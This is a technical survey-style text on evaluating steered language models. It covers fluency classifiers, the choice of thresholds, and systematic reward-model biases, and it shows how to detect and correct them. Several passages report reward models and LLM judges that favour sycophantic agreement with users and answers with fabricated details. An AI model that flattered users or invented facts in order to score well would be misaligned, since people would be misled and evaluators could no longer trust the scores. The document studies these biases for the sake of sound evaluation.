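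| Steering method | Gibberish (%) | Repetition (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging-based | 11.9 | 15.3 | 43.1 |
| Projection-based | 6.8 | 0.3 | 103.6 |
| Probe-calibrated | 0.7 | 17.3 | 131.1 |

Probe-calibrated steering produced the least gibberish and the most repetition, so the gibberish rate alone would have made it look better than it was. Zheng and colleagues' results also show a link between gibberish and length. Responses steered towards spirituality averaged 143 in length and contained no gibberish, while those steered towards truthfulness averaged 67 and had a gibberish rate of 11.8%. Steering may really have produced more gibberish in the shorter responses, or the detector may be more likely to flag short texts.

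### Document-quality classifiers

The broadest kind of classifier comes from work on filtering web pages. For NVIDIA's *Quality Classifier DeBERTa*, annotators labelled 22,828 samples of web text as high, medium or low quality. They considered grammar, clarity and coherence, but also accuracy, depth and usefulness. The classifier can therefore recognise an incoherent passage made up of grammatical sentences, but it can also give a fluent text a lower score because it is shallow.

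Ardoin and colleagues turned the three class probabilities into one score,

q = 0 · p(low) + 0.5 · p(medium) + 1 · p(high),

and used it to check whether steering had harmed four models. They had steered each model with random vectors to leave a hidden signature in its text. On a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, perplexity rose by an average of 26.7% while q fell by only 0.9%. They attribute the rise in perplexity to one model, Ministral-3-8B, and report that reading its output revealed no disruption of meaning.

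Steering probably did Ministral some harm, even though the average quality score across models barely changed. Ministral's perplexity rose from 8.12 to 17.99, and its quality score fell from 0.55 to 0.48. Llama-3.1-8B's quality score rose from 0.65 to 0.75, which roughly offset Ministral's fall in the average. Ministral also lost 5.5% to 6% of its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while no Llama model lost more than 2%.

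This classifier also often underrates high-quality text. In NVIDIA's evaluation, all three annotators rated 659 samples as high quality, but the classifier rated only 117 of them as high and 541 as medium. The score may therefore hardly change when prose declines from excellent to adequate.

### Preparing and scoring the text

An acceptability classifier should normally score one sentence at a time, since it was trained on single sentences. A document-quality classifier needs the whole response, but its input length is limited. NVIDIA's accepts 1,024 tokens, and the NVIDIA software that runs it has a default maximum of 6,000 characters. Text beyond the limit doesn't affect the score, so a response that deteriorates near its end can still score well. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter's *Model Card for FinerWeb Line Quality Classifier* describes a classifier that rates web text line by line, as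 a compromise between the two approaches.

The sentence scores then have to be combined into a score for each response. One option is to count a response as fluent only if every sentence passes, but this penalizes longer responses. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of good sentences and its errors are independent, a flawless three-sentence response passes 86% of the time and a flawless 20-sentence response only 36% of the time. It is fairer to take the mean probability or the share of passing sentences within each response, and then average over responses. Pooling the sentences from all responses would give the longest responses the most weight.

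Scoring sentences separately misses repetition, because a good sentence gets the same high score the tenth time it appears. A repetition rate like the one Zheng and colleagues report can measure it.

Several features of chat-model output can lower a score without any loss of fluency:

- **Truncated endings.** A token limit often cuts a response off mid-sentence. The researcher can raise the limit or drop the unfinished sentence from both systems' responses. If nothing is left after that, perhaps because the model wrote one endless sentence, the response should count as a failure and stay in the average.
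- **Supplied openings.** Blas and colleagues started every reply to their open-ended test questions with "I would". A classifier that receives only the words the model added will see a fragment, so the opening should go back on before scoring.
- **Lists and headings.** "Two large eggs" is a perfectly good list item but not a sentence. An acceptability classifier should score only the full sentences, and the paper should report how much text this leaves out.
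- **Code and markup.** Code needs a test of its own and should come out before scoring. Formatting symbols should come out too, while the words they format stay in.

Ardoin and colleagues found that the NVIDIA classifier penalises markdown, the plain-text symbols that chat models use for headings and bold type, whatever the quality of the content. They argue that comparing steered with unsteered text is still valid because the formatting stays constant. That holds only if steering doesn't change the formatting. A steered model that stops using markdown could get a higher quality score without writing any better.

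Running a few clearly good and clearly scrambled sentences through the whole script before scoring the real data quickly exposes reversed labels and faulty clean-up.

### Choosing a threshold

Unlike a mean probability, the share of texts classed as fluent depends on a threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine the result. Suppose a classifier gives the following scores to ten responses from an unmodified model and ten from a steered one.

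| Model | Scores | Mean | At least 0.5 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.84 | 80% | 80% |
| Steered | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.72, 0.31 | 0.86 | 90% | 40% |

Nine of the steered model's ten responses count as fluent at a threshold of 0.5, but only four do at 0.95. As a result, the steered model scores higher than the unmodified model at the first threshold and far lower at the second.

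Neither threshold is inherently correct. At 0.5, the classifier flags only texts it rates as more likely bad than good. At 0.95, it also flags texts with small blemishes and some that are merely unusual. A score of 0.95 can be read as a 95% chance that the text is well formed only if someone has checked the classifier's probabilities on that kind of text.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Blas and colleagues used their strict cut-off of 0.95 on a CoLA classifier partly to filter training material. They generated 35,000 short first-person statements for each trait and each opposite, then kept 500 that were fluent and sufficiently different from one another. With so many candidates, losing some good statements hardly mattered. An evaluation has no spare responses, so every false alarm counts against the model.

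Blas and colleagues used limits relative to the unsteered model when they searched for the best steering strength. They stopped increasing the strength if mean fluency fell below 95% of the unsteered mean, or if more than 5% of replies scored below 90% of that mean. With an unsteered mean of 0.96, the steered mean would have to be at least 0.912, and no more than 5% of replies could score below 0.864. A reply that scored 0.90 would fail the fixed cut-off but would not count toward that 5%. They also stopped if the model gave identical answers at three strengths in a row, which catches a collapse that a fluency classifier might miss.

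Relative limits suit this experiment because the replies were at most 64 tokens long, so many probably ended mid-sentence. Truncation lowers the scores of both steered and unsteered replies, so comparing them cancels much of the effect. The limits may not transfer to other models or longer answers, because Blas and colleagues set them based on where fluency began to decay in their own experiment.

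A single reply can also decide whether a set of replies exceeds a limit on the share of bad ones. Blas and colleagues later retested each steering vector at ten evenly spaced strengths, from zero to the best one they had found. The replies failed the fluency test in 32 of these retests, and in three-quarters of those failures they would have passed with one fewer bad reply.

A researcher who has no established threshold can first score the unmodified model's responses, read a sample to confirm that they are sound, and set the threshold so that it flags about 5% of the responses. The researcher should fix the threshold before seeing the altered model's scores. Reporting the mean score and the share of responses flagged at each of two thresholds lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of threshold.

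## Where reward models misjudge helpfulness

Averaging over many prompts cancels a reward model's random errors but not its systematic ones. If the model scores long answers too high, a comparison of two systems will be biased towards the one that writes longer answers, however many prompts the researcher uses. Giving both systems the same prompts doesn't remove this bias, because it depends on the responses.

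Such errors are hard to measure in ordinary text because longer answers, for example, are often more complete. Researchers therefore edit a response to change one feature, such as its length, and compare the scores before and after. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, mostly on questions with known answers, to count how often a feature made a wrong answer outscore a right one.

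Three of the five reward models, called Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B for short, belong to the family introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They share a training recipe but start from different language models. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard of reward models at the time of the tests. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is the older DeBERTa model that Pant used to rank the versions of OPT-350M.

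### Length

Fein and colleagues tested how length affects reward model scores on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. For each problem, a small chat model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). It then rewrote the correct solution in a wordier form (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length would score the short and wordy correct versions above the incorrect solution equally often.

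| Reward model | Short correct solution beats incorrect one (%) | Long correct solution beats incorrect one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

When the two solutions were of similar length, the DeBERTa model did no better than guessing. Its 83.7% therefore came from scoring longer text higher, not from checking the maths. The experiment had no long incorrect solutions, but the model would probably have scored those higher too.

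The four newer models err in the opposite direction, often scoring a padded but correct solution below a wrong one. Scoring it below a concise correct solution would be reasonable. The models' developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Some of the drop may be deserved, since a small model that nearly triples the length of a solution can introduce mistakes.

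The newer models penalise length only on some prompts. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of task, all five reward models tended to score longer responses higher, perhaps partly because those responses were better. The rank correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. A steered model that becomes wordier could gain reward on one scorer or set of prompts and lose it on another. Reporting each system's average response length alongside its reward lets readers see when length might explain a result.

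### Formatting

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has a Hard section in which style conflicts with quality. According to results collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 42.1% there, below the 50% expected from guessing. Skywork-Llama-8B scored 86.5%, so newer training data has removed much of the problem.

*BiasReducer* (2026) built a similar test from real votes on Chatbot Arena. It kept 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and used at least as much markdown. A reward model that always favoured the shorter response would get every pair right, so the test can detect a bias towards longer responses but not the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found.

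A reward model's formatting preferences also vary with the type of question. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested Skywork-Llama-8B on seven formatting features. On 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A reward model that shows no formatting bias on a general benchmark may therefore still be biased on the prompts in a particular study.

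### Hedged answers

An honest answer sometimes has to admit uncertainty. Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat such admissions by starting some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible answers as follows:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect).

Hedging the correct answer and leaving the incorrect one plain reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The loss was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer models. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain incorrect one only 26.5% of the time.

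Hedging should raise the score of a wrong answer, because it warns the reader. But when Skywork-Llama-8B scored pairs of wrong answers, one hedged and one not, it gave the unhedged version the higher score in more than 99% of the maths pairs and at least 90% of the pairs on the other three question sets. The only clear exception among the five reward models was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time on general-knowledge questions.

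Steering a model towards modesty or anxiety will probably make it hedge more. This could lower the reward even if every answer stayed correct, and steering towards confidence could raise the reward without improving any answer. The effect may be smaller in long responses, where a hedge would make up less of the text than it did in this experiment. Counting hedging phrases in both systems' outputs takes little effort and shows whether the problem could arise.

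### Agreement with the user and the order of options

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues studied a simple form of it. They added a user's guess to each question and checked whether the reward model then favoured the matching answer. They kept only questions it had answered correctly without a guess, so a switch to a wrong answer couldn't be due to a lack of knowledge.

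| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong guess (%, ideally 0) | Agreement with a correct guess (%, ideally 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B has the best result in the right-hand column and nearly the worst in the left-hand one, which suggests that its scores often favor the user's view whether or not it is right. The DeBERTa model agreed with correct and incorrect guesses about equally often. Adding a guess, even a correct one, displaced many of the answers it had ranked highest, so its scores seem unstable as well as sycophantic.

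Reward models' scores also depend on the order of the options within a question. LLM judges have a different order effect, because they see two responses together and may favour the one in a particular position. A reward model scores each response separately, but the prompt may still list four possible answers. The DeBERTa model was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the other four models were generally more accurate when it came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference was 24 points on maths questions and less than 2 on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. This order effect could distort a comparison if steering makes a model choose the first option more often.

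The underlying language model influences these errors. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models share a training recipe, but the gap between first and last position on maths questions was 24 points for the one built on Llama and 7.5 points for the one built on Qwen.

### The styles of particular language models

Reward models may also favour text that reads like the work of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this resemblance with ten language models. For a language model m, a prompt x and a response y, they computed

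s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes),

which is high when m finds the response easy to predict. They then subtracted the median value for the other nine models:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_k(y | x) over the other models k.

A high Δs_m means that the response is closer to m's usual writing than to the other models'. Across 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, the correlation between Δs_m and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. However, all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text resembling the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The largest of these correlations accounts for about 14% of the variation in reward ranks.

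Fein and colleagues interpret this as contamination by style. The result is weaker evidence than their results on length and hedging because they didn't hold quality fixed, and text that resembles a good model's output may be better.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide more direct evidence by training reward models themselves. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. They defined memorisation as

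average P(preferred over rejected) when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not.

A high value means that the model gets a pair right only if it has seen the answer. The researchers then looked for features of the pairs that predicted these values.

The PRISM dataset contains responses from 21 language models. The model that wrote each response was a strong predictor of memorisation, although the reward models could infer its identity only from the text. On unseen pairs, accuracy fell sharply when a user had preferred a response from a normally unpopular model. Training on those pairs corrected most of the errors. The reward models had apparently learned which models people usually like and memorised the exceptions. Such a reward model could give a steered response a lower score because it no longer sounds like a popular chat model.

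In the other dataset, COMMUNITY, each set of responses comes from a single model, so the reward models can't use this shortcut. They instead did badly on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models were memorising how the dataset had been assembled. Another possibility is that these users wanted different things from a chatbot.

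The reward models also tended to give higher scores to longer responses and ones that complied with the request. They had to memorise many of the cases in which a user preferred a very short answer or a refusal. This is a concern for unlearning, where a model may be right to decline a question about material it was supposed to forget. The evidence is limited because each pair was left out of training only five times and the analysis shows associations, not causes. A smaller version of the experiments with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions.

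### Jargon, vagueness and lists

A reward model's preference for a feature is only an error if people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) therefore compared reward models with human raters on five features, using 100 questions for each: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. This follows the method of *RATE*, which compares two rewritten texts so that the side effects of rewriting appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

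The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs; guessing would give 50%. Even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree, because a vote among three people is noisy. But for jargon and vagueness, the disagreement was above 50%. The models gave higher scores to responses that used needless technical terms or made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

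Lists gave a different result. The reward models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The models' preferences alone would have made lists seem the worst of the five problems.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced these preferences to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models greatly amplified this slight tendency. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people judging the same edited pairs.

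LLM judges have the same problem. The study also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The three tested models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### Errors found by automated search

All these experiments test features that researchers already suspected. Wang and colleagues automated the search for new ones. A language model reads several responses to a prompt with their rewards and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Another language model then adds each feature to existing responses with as few other changes as possible. For a feature A, the search computes two quantities:

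- R(A), the average change in reward when the feature is present.
- J(A), the share of pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, prefers the version with the feature.

A feature counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, which means the reward model favours it but the judge doesn't. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations of them and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues ran it on Skywork-Llama-8B with 20 topics. It produced 17 candidates from seven topics. Ten of the candidates passed a final test on new prompts with three editing models.

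The strangest error involved extra spaces between words. The search found it by chance, after a response with a typing error led it to test typographical mistakes. Most of these mistakes lowered the reward, but extra spaces raised it. In one round, triple spaces raised the reward by an average of 0.41 points, while the judge preferred the spaced version in only 3% of pairs. The effect appeared on most, but not all, conversational topics. Collapsing repeated spaces in both systems' outputs before scoring removes this error.

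A more serious problem is that reward models can favour invented facts. On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favoured unsupported quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues then added specific but false details to the answers. The reward rose by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the false version only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size on a single pair would mean a 93% chance that people prefer the answer with the invented details. If fine-tuning makes a model fabricate more, its reward could rise, so a study of such a model also needs a separate fact check.

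Claude decided which features were undesirable, which limits what the search can establish. Some candidates are debatable, such as advising a distressed user to speak with a mental health professional. The audit also covered only one reward model in depth. *RewardExplainer* (2026) ran a different search on RM-Mistral-7B and found six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The last suggests that not every admission of doubt lowers the reward, and a stated probability may affect it differently from "I'm not entirely sure".

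### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct reward models without retraining them. As in steering, they start from a difference between two average activations, here for responses with a feature and matching responses without it. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction p. For each new response, they remove the part of the final activations h that lies along p:

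h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the whole component disappears. This operation is called a projection. Because the reward is a linear function of the final activations, r = w · h + b, the corrected reward is

r_new = r − α(p · h)(w · p).

The correction therefore subtracts the part of the reward that comes through direction p. If bias and useful information both lie along p, it removes both.

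The correction for length worked well on three of the five models. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the two Qwen-based models gained 8 and 10 points. Skywork-Llama-8B gained only 2 points. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because its preference for length had been its only means of distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. The correction for hedging reduced the average penalty from 22.6 points to almost zero. The correction reduced the effect of option order less consistently.

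These corrections reduced overall accuracy only slightly, with average performance on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3% at most. But they can change the scale of the scores considerably. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. A researcher comparing two systems therefore needs to apply the same correction to both and refit any conversion from score gaps to probabilities.

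The best strength α also varies between reward models. In another experiment, the reward model chose between answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence, and Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level it chose and whether it had ranked the correct answer first. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

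The correction did not work well on sycophancy. On one set of questions, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong guesses from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model had originally got wrong, its agreement with users who gave the right answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The correction had made the model less likely to agree with users in general. Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the reward models' activations to distinguish agreement with a right user from agreement with a wrong one. Most did little better than guessing, which suggests that both kinds of agreement lie along much the same direction in the activations.

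Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to model style as resistant to correction, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the same type of test, removing one direction left classifiers detecting style with close to chance accuracy for four of the five reward models. For three of the five, accuracy ended up closer to chance for style than for length, which they count as easy to correct. However, style had been harder to detect than length before the removal.

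Someone with the budget can retrain the reward model instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature, to teach the reward models to score that feature lower. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. The reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did, so the extra training made them score both too low. *SteerRM* (2026) instead suppresses the reward models' internal features linked to formatting, and reports a smaller formatting bias with little change in how the models judge content.

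A researcher who only wants to evaluate outputs could try several corrections to the reward model and pick the one that gives the best result. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the correction before scoring and reporting both the original and corrected rewards.

### Raters, shortcuts and disagreement between users

A reward can mislead because the raters preferred the wrong thing, because the reward model learned a shortcut, or because users want different things. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the scores look the same in all three cases.

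Lists may be an example of a problem with raters. When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models learned this preference, and the new raters shared it. If a researcher believes that lists make explanations worse, for instance because readers remember less, a more accurate reward model won't help, since it would only reproduce the raters' preference more closely. The researcher needs raters with better instructions, or a direct test of what readers learn.

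Favoring jargon and triple spaces looks more like a shortcut. The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study favored jargon but people didn't, and it is hard to imagine that annotators wanted extra spaces. Here the reward model has learned the wrong pattern from its training data, so correcting its activations or adding training pairs can help.

Disagreement between users is harder to fix, because no single score can be right for everyone. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the PRISM pairs with middling accuracy, whether or not the reward model had trained on them, often involved opinionated answers to politically charged questions. Users could reasonably disagree about which answer was better. A reward model trained on all their choices will tend to learn the average or majority view.

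Models can misjudge which response a particular user would prefer even when the prompt describes that user's preferences. On synthetic preference pairs that varied in values and in style, such as warmth and verbosity, the best language models and reward models chose the right response more than 99% of the time when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences, but less than 75% of the time when it contained the user's full profile. They could follow a stated preference but often failed to pick out the relevant one from a longer description. In a study that steers a model to be warmer, a higher average reward is therefore not enough to conclude that most users would be happier.

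A small test with new raters can help identify the source of an error. The researcher edits about 100 responses to add the suspect feature and asks several people to compare each edited response with the original. If the raters mostly agree with each other and their preferences match the reward model's scores, the scores reflect a common human taste, which may or may not be a good one. If the raters agree with each other but their preferences don't match the scores, the model has probably learned a shortcut. If the raters are divided, the researcher should report how the votes split, because a majority label would hide the disagreement.

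### Whether an output labelled "helpfulness" measures it

Some reward models have several outputs, with names such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. Using only the helpfulness output may not avoid these problems, because it is named for what the developers intended it to measure and may measure something else.

ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, has 19 such outputs. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, its helpfulness output scored the preferred response higher only 43% of the time. However, that dataset combines pairs in which annotators chose the more helpful response with pairs in which they chose the less harmful one. Annotators can prefer a refusal in the second kind of pair, so even a good measure of helpfulness should sometimes disagree with them.

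HelpSteer2 allows a fairer test because its raters scored helpfulness separately. On 200 pairs that differed by at least two points in helpfulness and at most one point in any other rating, the helpfulness output gave the more helpful response the higher score 67% of the time, so it had learned something about helpfulness. But the outputs for other qualities did better on the same task: safety, harmlessness and instruction-following were each right 71% of the time, and engagement 72%.

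Differences of four or five points on 200 pairs could be due to chance, but the helpfulness output showed no advantage even on pairs chosen to suit it. One reason is that the qualities overlap. Across 1,600 responses, ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness outputs correlated at 0.94, the same as the human ratings of those qualities in HelpSteer2. A reward model can't learn to separate two qualities from ratings that barely separate them. Before relying on an output named for a quality, a researcher should check that it beats the model's other outputs on pairs that differ mainly in that quality.

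## Where fluency scores misjudge text

A fluency classifier can flag well-formed text (a false alarm) or pass text that a reader would reject (a miss). The easiest way to look for false alarms is to score human-written sentences and count how many fail. Krishna and colleagues did this with the CoLA classifier they used to grade style-transfer systems. It passed 89.7% of the human-written reference sentences in their formality data, but only 79.1% of those in a dataset that pairs lines from Shakespeare's plays with modern versions.

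They took these rates as confirmation that the classifier works, because it accepts most human sentences. But it also rejects one human sentence in ten in the formality dataset and one in five in the Shakespeare dataset. Their own system's rewrites passed 90.4% and 85.2% of the time, so by this measure they were more fluent than the human sentences the system had to match. The 0.7-point lead on formality could easily be chance. The six-point lead on Shakespeare probably arose because the system's sentences were plainer than the originals.

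The 79.1% pass rate probably overstates how often Shakespeare's own lines pass. A system that copied its input unchanged also scored 79.1%, as would happen if each sentence served once as input and once as reference. The figure would then average Shakespeare's lines with their modern versions. When Krishna and colleagues scored lines from the plays separately, as one part of a larger collection, only 59.9% passed.

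### Dialect, verse and speech

That larger collection contains sentences in 11 styles. The table compares the pass rate of the genuine sentences with that of the system's imitations, which it made by rewriting sentences from the other ten styles.

| Style | Genuine sentences that pass (%) | Imitations that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| American prose, 1990–2010 | 96.8 | 87.7 |
| American prose, 1890–1910 | 91.2 | 86.7 |
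| American prose, 1810–1830 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| The Bible | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Tweets | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| Song lyrics | 78.9 | 79.4 |
| Transcribed conversation | 63.1 | 77.0 |
| Shakespeare | 59.9 | 76.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 56.4 | 71.6 |
| James Joyce | 48.2 | 79.8 |
| Romantic poetry | 40.2 | 58.9 |

The classifier was trained on example sentences from linguistics books, and it passes less text as the writing departs from ordinary edited prose. Krishna and colleagues warn that fluency scores on this collection could mislead for that reason. In the last five rows, the imitations pass far more often than the genuine sentences, probably because they only partly match the style. A separate style classifier labelled 87.1% of Joyce's sentences as his, but only 43.0% of the imitations. The rest presumably stayed closer to ordinary prose, which the fluency classifier accepts.

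Better imitation can therefore lower the fluency score. When Krishna and colleagues let the system choose its words more freely, the share of its poems that the style classifier recognised as poetry rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, but the share rated fluent fell from 58.9% to 40.3%, almost exactly the rate for real poems. False alarms can't account for the whole drop, because freer word choice also causes real mistakes. The share of modern prose imitations rated fluent fell too, from 87.7% to 76.1%.

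The figure for African American English matters most for fairness. The dialect has its own consistent grammar, including double negatives, but CoLA's labels mostly describe standard English. Some of the failures come from the spelling and clipped phrasing common in tweets, but tweets in general still pass 79.9% of the time, 23.5 points more than tweets in African American English. A model that answered speakers of the dialect in their own dialect would score lower than one that answered them in standard English.

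The 11 styles don't include technical writing or writing by people who learned English as a second language. Technical writing shares some features, such as rare words and dense syntax, with the styles that often fail, so false alarms are likely there too, but their rate is unknown until someone measures it. Second-language writing is harder to test because it contains real errors that the classifier should flag, so a low pass rate doesn't show how many of the flagged sentences were fine.

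Even a small change of style can affect a steering experiment. Suppose steering leaves a model's grammar intact but makes 30% of its sentences read like tweets. At the rates in the table, its pass rate would fall from 96.8% to 0.7 × 96.8 + 0.3 × 79.9 = 91.7%, which is 94.8% of the original rate. If the mean score fell by the same proportion, it would drop below Blas and colleagues' 95% limit and end the search for a steering strength, even though the text was still grammatical.

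Steering seems to cause such changes. In Adarsh and colleagues' study of discourse features, metaphors became significantly more common in 76% of the combinations of model and dataset, while formality fell in 46% and rose in 30%. A fluency classifier may therefore wrongly flag steered text more often than unsteered text, which would bias a comparison between them.

### Good sentences in a bad text

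A well-formed sentence can be nonsense in its context. Krishna and colleagues' system rewrote Shakespeare's "Have you importuned him by any means?" in the style of the Bible. It confused "importune", which means to pester, with "import", and produced a question about whether the listener had ever tried to import him. It also turned a sentence about a machine made of little straws of carbon into "Machine made of straw." A classifier given only the output cannot detect either mistake.

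Repetition is more common in steered text. When Macocco and colleagues steered a model towards the concept "carrot", it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The sentence is odd but grammatical, so neither a sentence-by-sentence classifier nor perplexity would flag the repetition.

Macocco and colleagues found that a much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, detects this fault. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. Five copies of the sentence have 50 words but still six different ones, so the ratio falls to 0.12.

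Macocco and colleagues compared the type-token ratio with perplexity across 48 combinations of model and method, averaging each measure over about 1,000 outputs per combination. An LLM judge rated the fluency of the same outputs. Across the 48 averages, the rank correlation with the judge's ratings was 0.81 for the ratio and 0 for perplexity. This supports using the ratio alongside a classifier, but not in place of one, because shuffling the words of a sentence leaves its ratio unchanged and six unrelated words in a row get a perfect 1. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer and common words recur, so comparisons need texts of similar length. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for future steering methods that do subtler damage.

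Steering can also cause problems that a fluency score isn't meant to measure. In Adarsh and colleagues' tests, steering significantly increased ambiguity in 94% of cases and contradiction in 91%. The use of evidence to support claims fell in 49% of cases and rose in 33%. Reasoning became shallower in Llama and Gemma but deeper in Qwen. A classifier may be right to rate a self-contradictory answer as fluent, but that rating isn't evidence that steering did no harm.

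These results depend on an LLM judge that scored each feature from 0 to 2. The judge agreed only moderately with a human annotator on 120 pairs of steered and unsteered texts, with an average weighted kappa of 0.48 for the 12 more common features. Scores for some features, such as reasoning depth, may also partly reflect answer length.

Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo the changes by adding a second steering vector. This restored reasoning depth in 63% of the cases where steering had removed it. They then read 484 outputs in which the second vector had successfully corrected a feature, and found that 16.3% contained repetition and 4.1% were nonsensical. The score for the corrected feature was back to normal in all 484, so it did not reflect these faults.

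### Agreement with human ratings

Pass rates on human text measure only false alarms. To learn how well a score tracks fluency in general, researchers compare it with people's ratings of the same outputs. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for a classifier in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* and found almost no agreement. They ran a competition to rewrite 875 toxic Russian sentences politely. Russian had no equivalent of CoLA at the time, so they trained the classifier to recognise sentences in which they had randomly replaced, deleted or shuffled words. Ten to 12 native speakers rated each sentence, and an output counted as fluent if it was at least as fluent as the toxic original.

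| Source of the rewrites | Fluency by classifier | Fluency by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, ruT5-large | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Model with adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Deletion of toxic words from a list | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned baseline, ruT5-base | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Human references | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The human references received the second-lowest classifier score of the 15 entries. They scored below a program that only cut words out of sentences, even though deleted words were among the faults in the classifier's training data. The classifier was most wrong about a model whose developers had added artificial sentences with very high automatic scores to its training data. The model's outputs received nearly perfect classifier scores, but human readers rejected three-quarters of them.

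For single sentences, the rank correlation with the raters was 0.015 for the fluency classifier and 0.418 for the toxicity classifier. Across the averages of the 15 entries, the Pearson correlation for fluency was −0.12, but that figure depends heavily on one or two entries. Recalculated from the published averages, it is 0.45 without the adversarially trained model, and 0.25 without either that model or a baseline that scored 1.00 on both measures because it copied its input.

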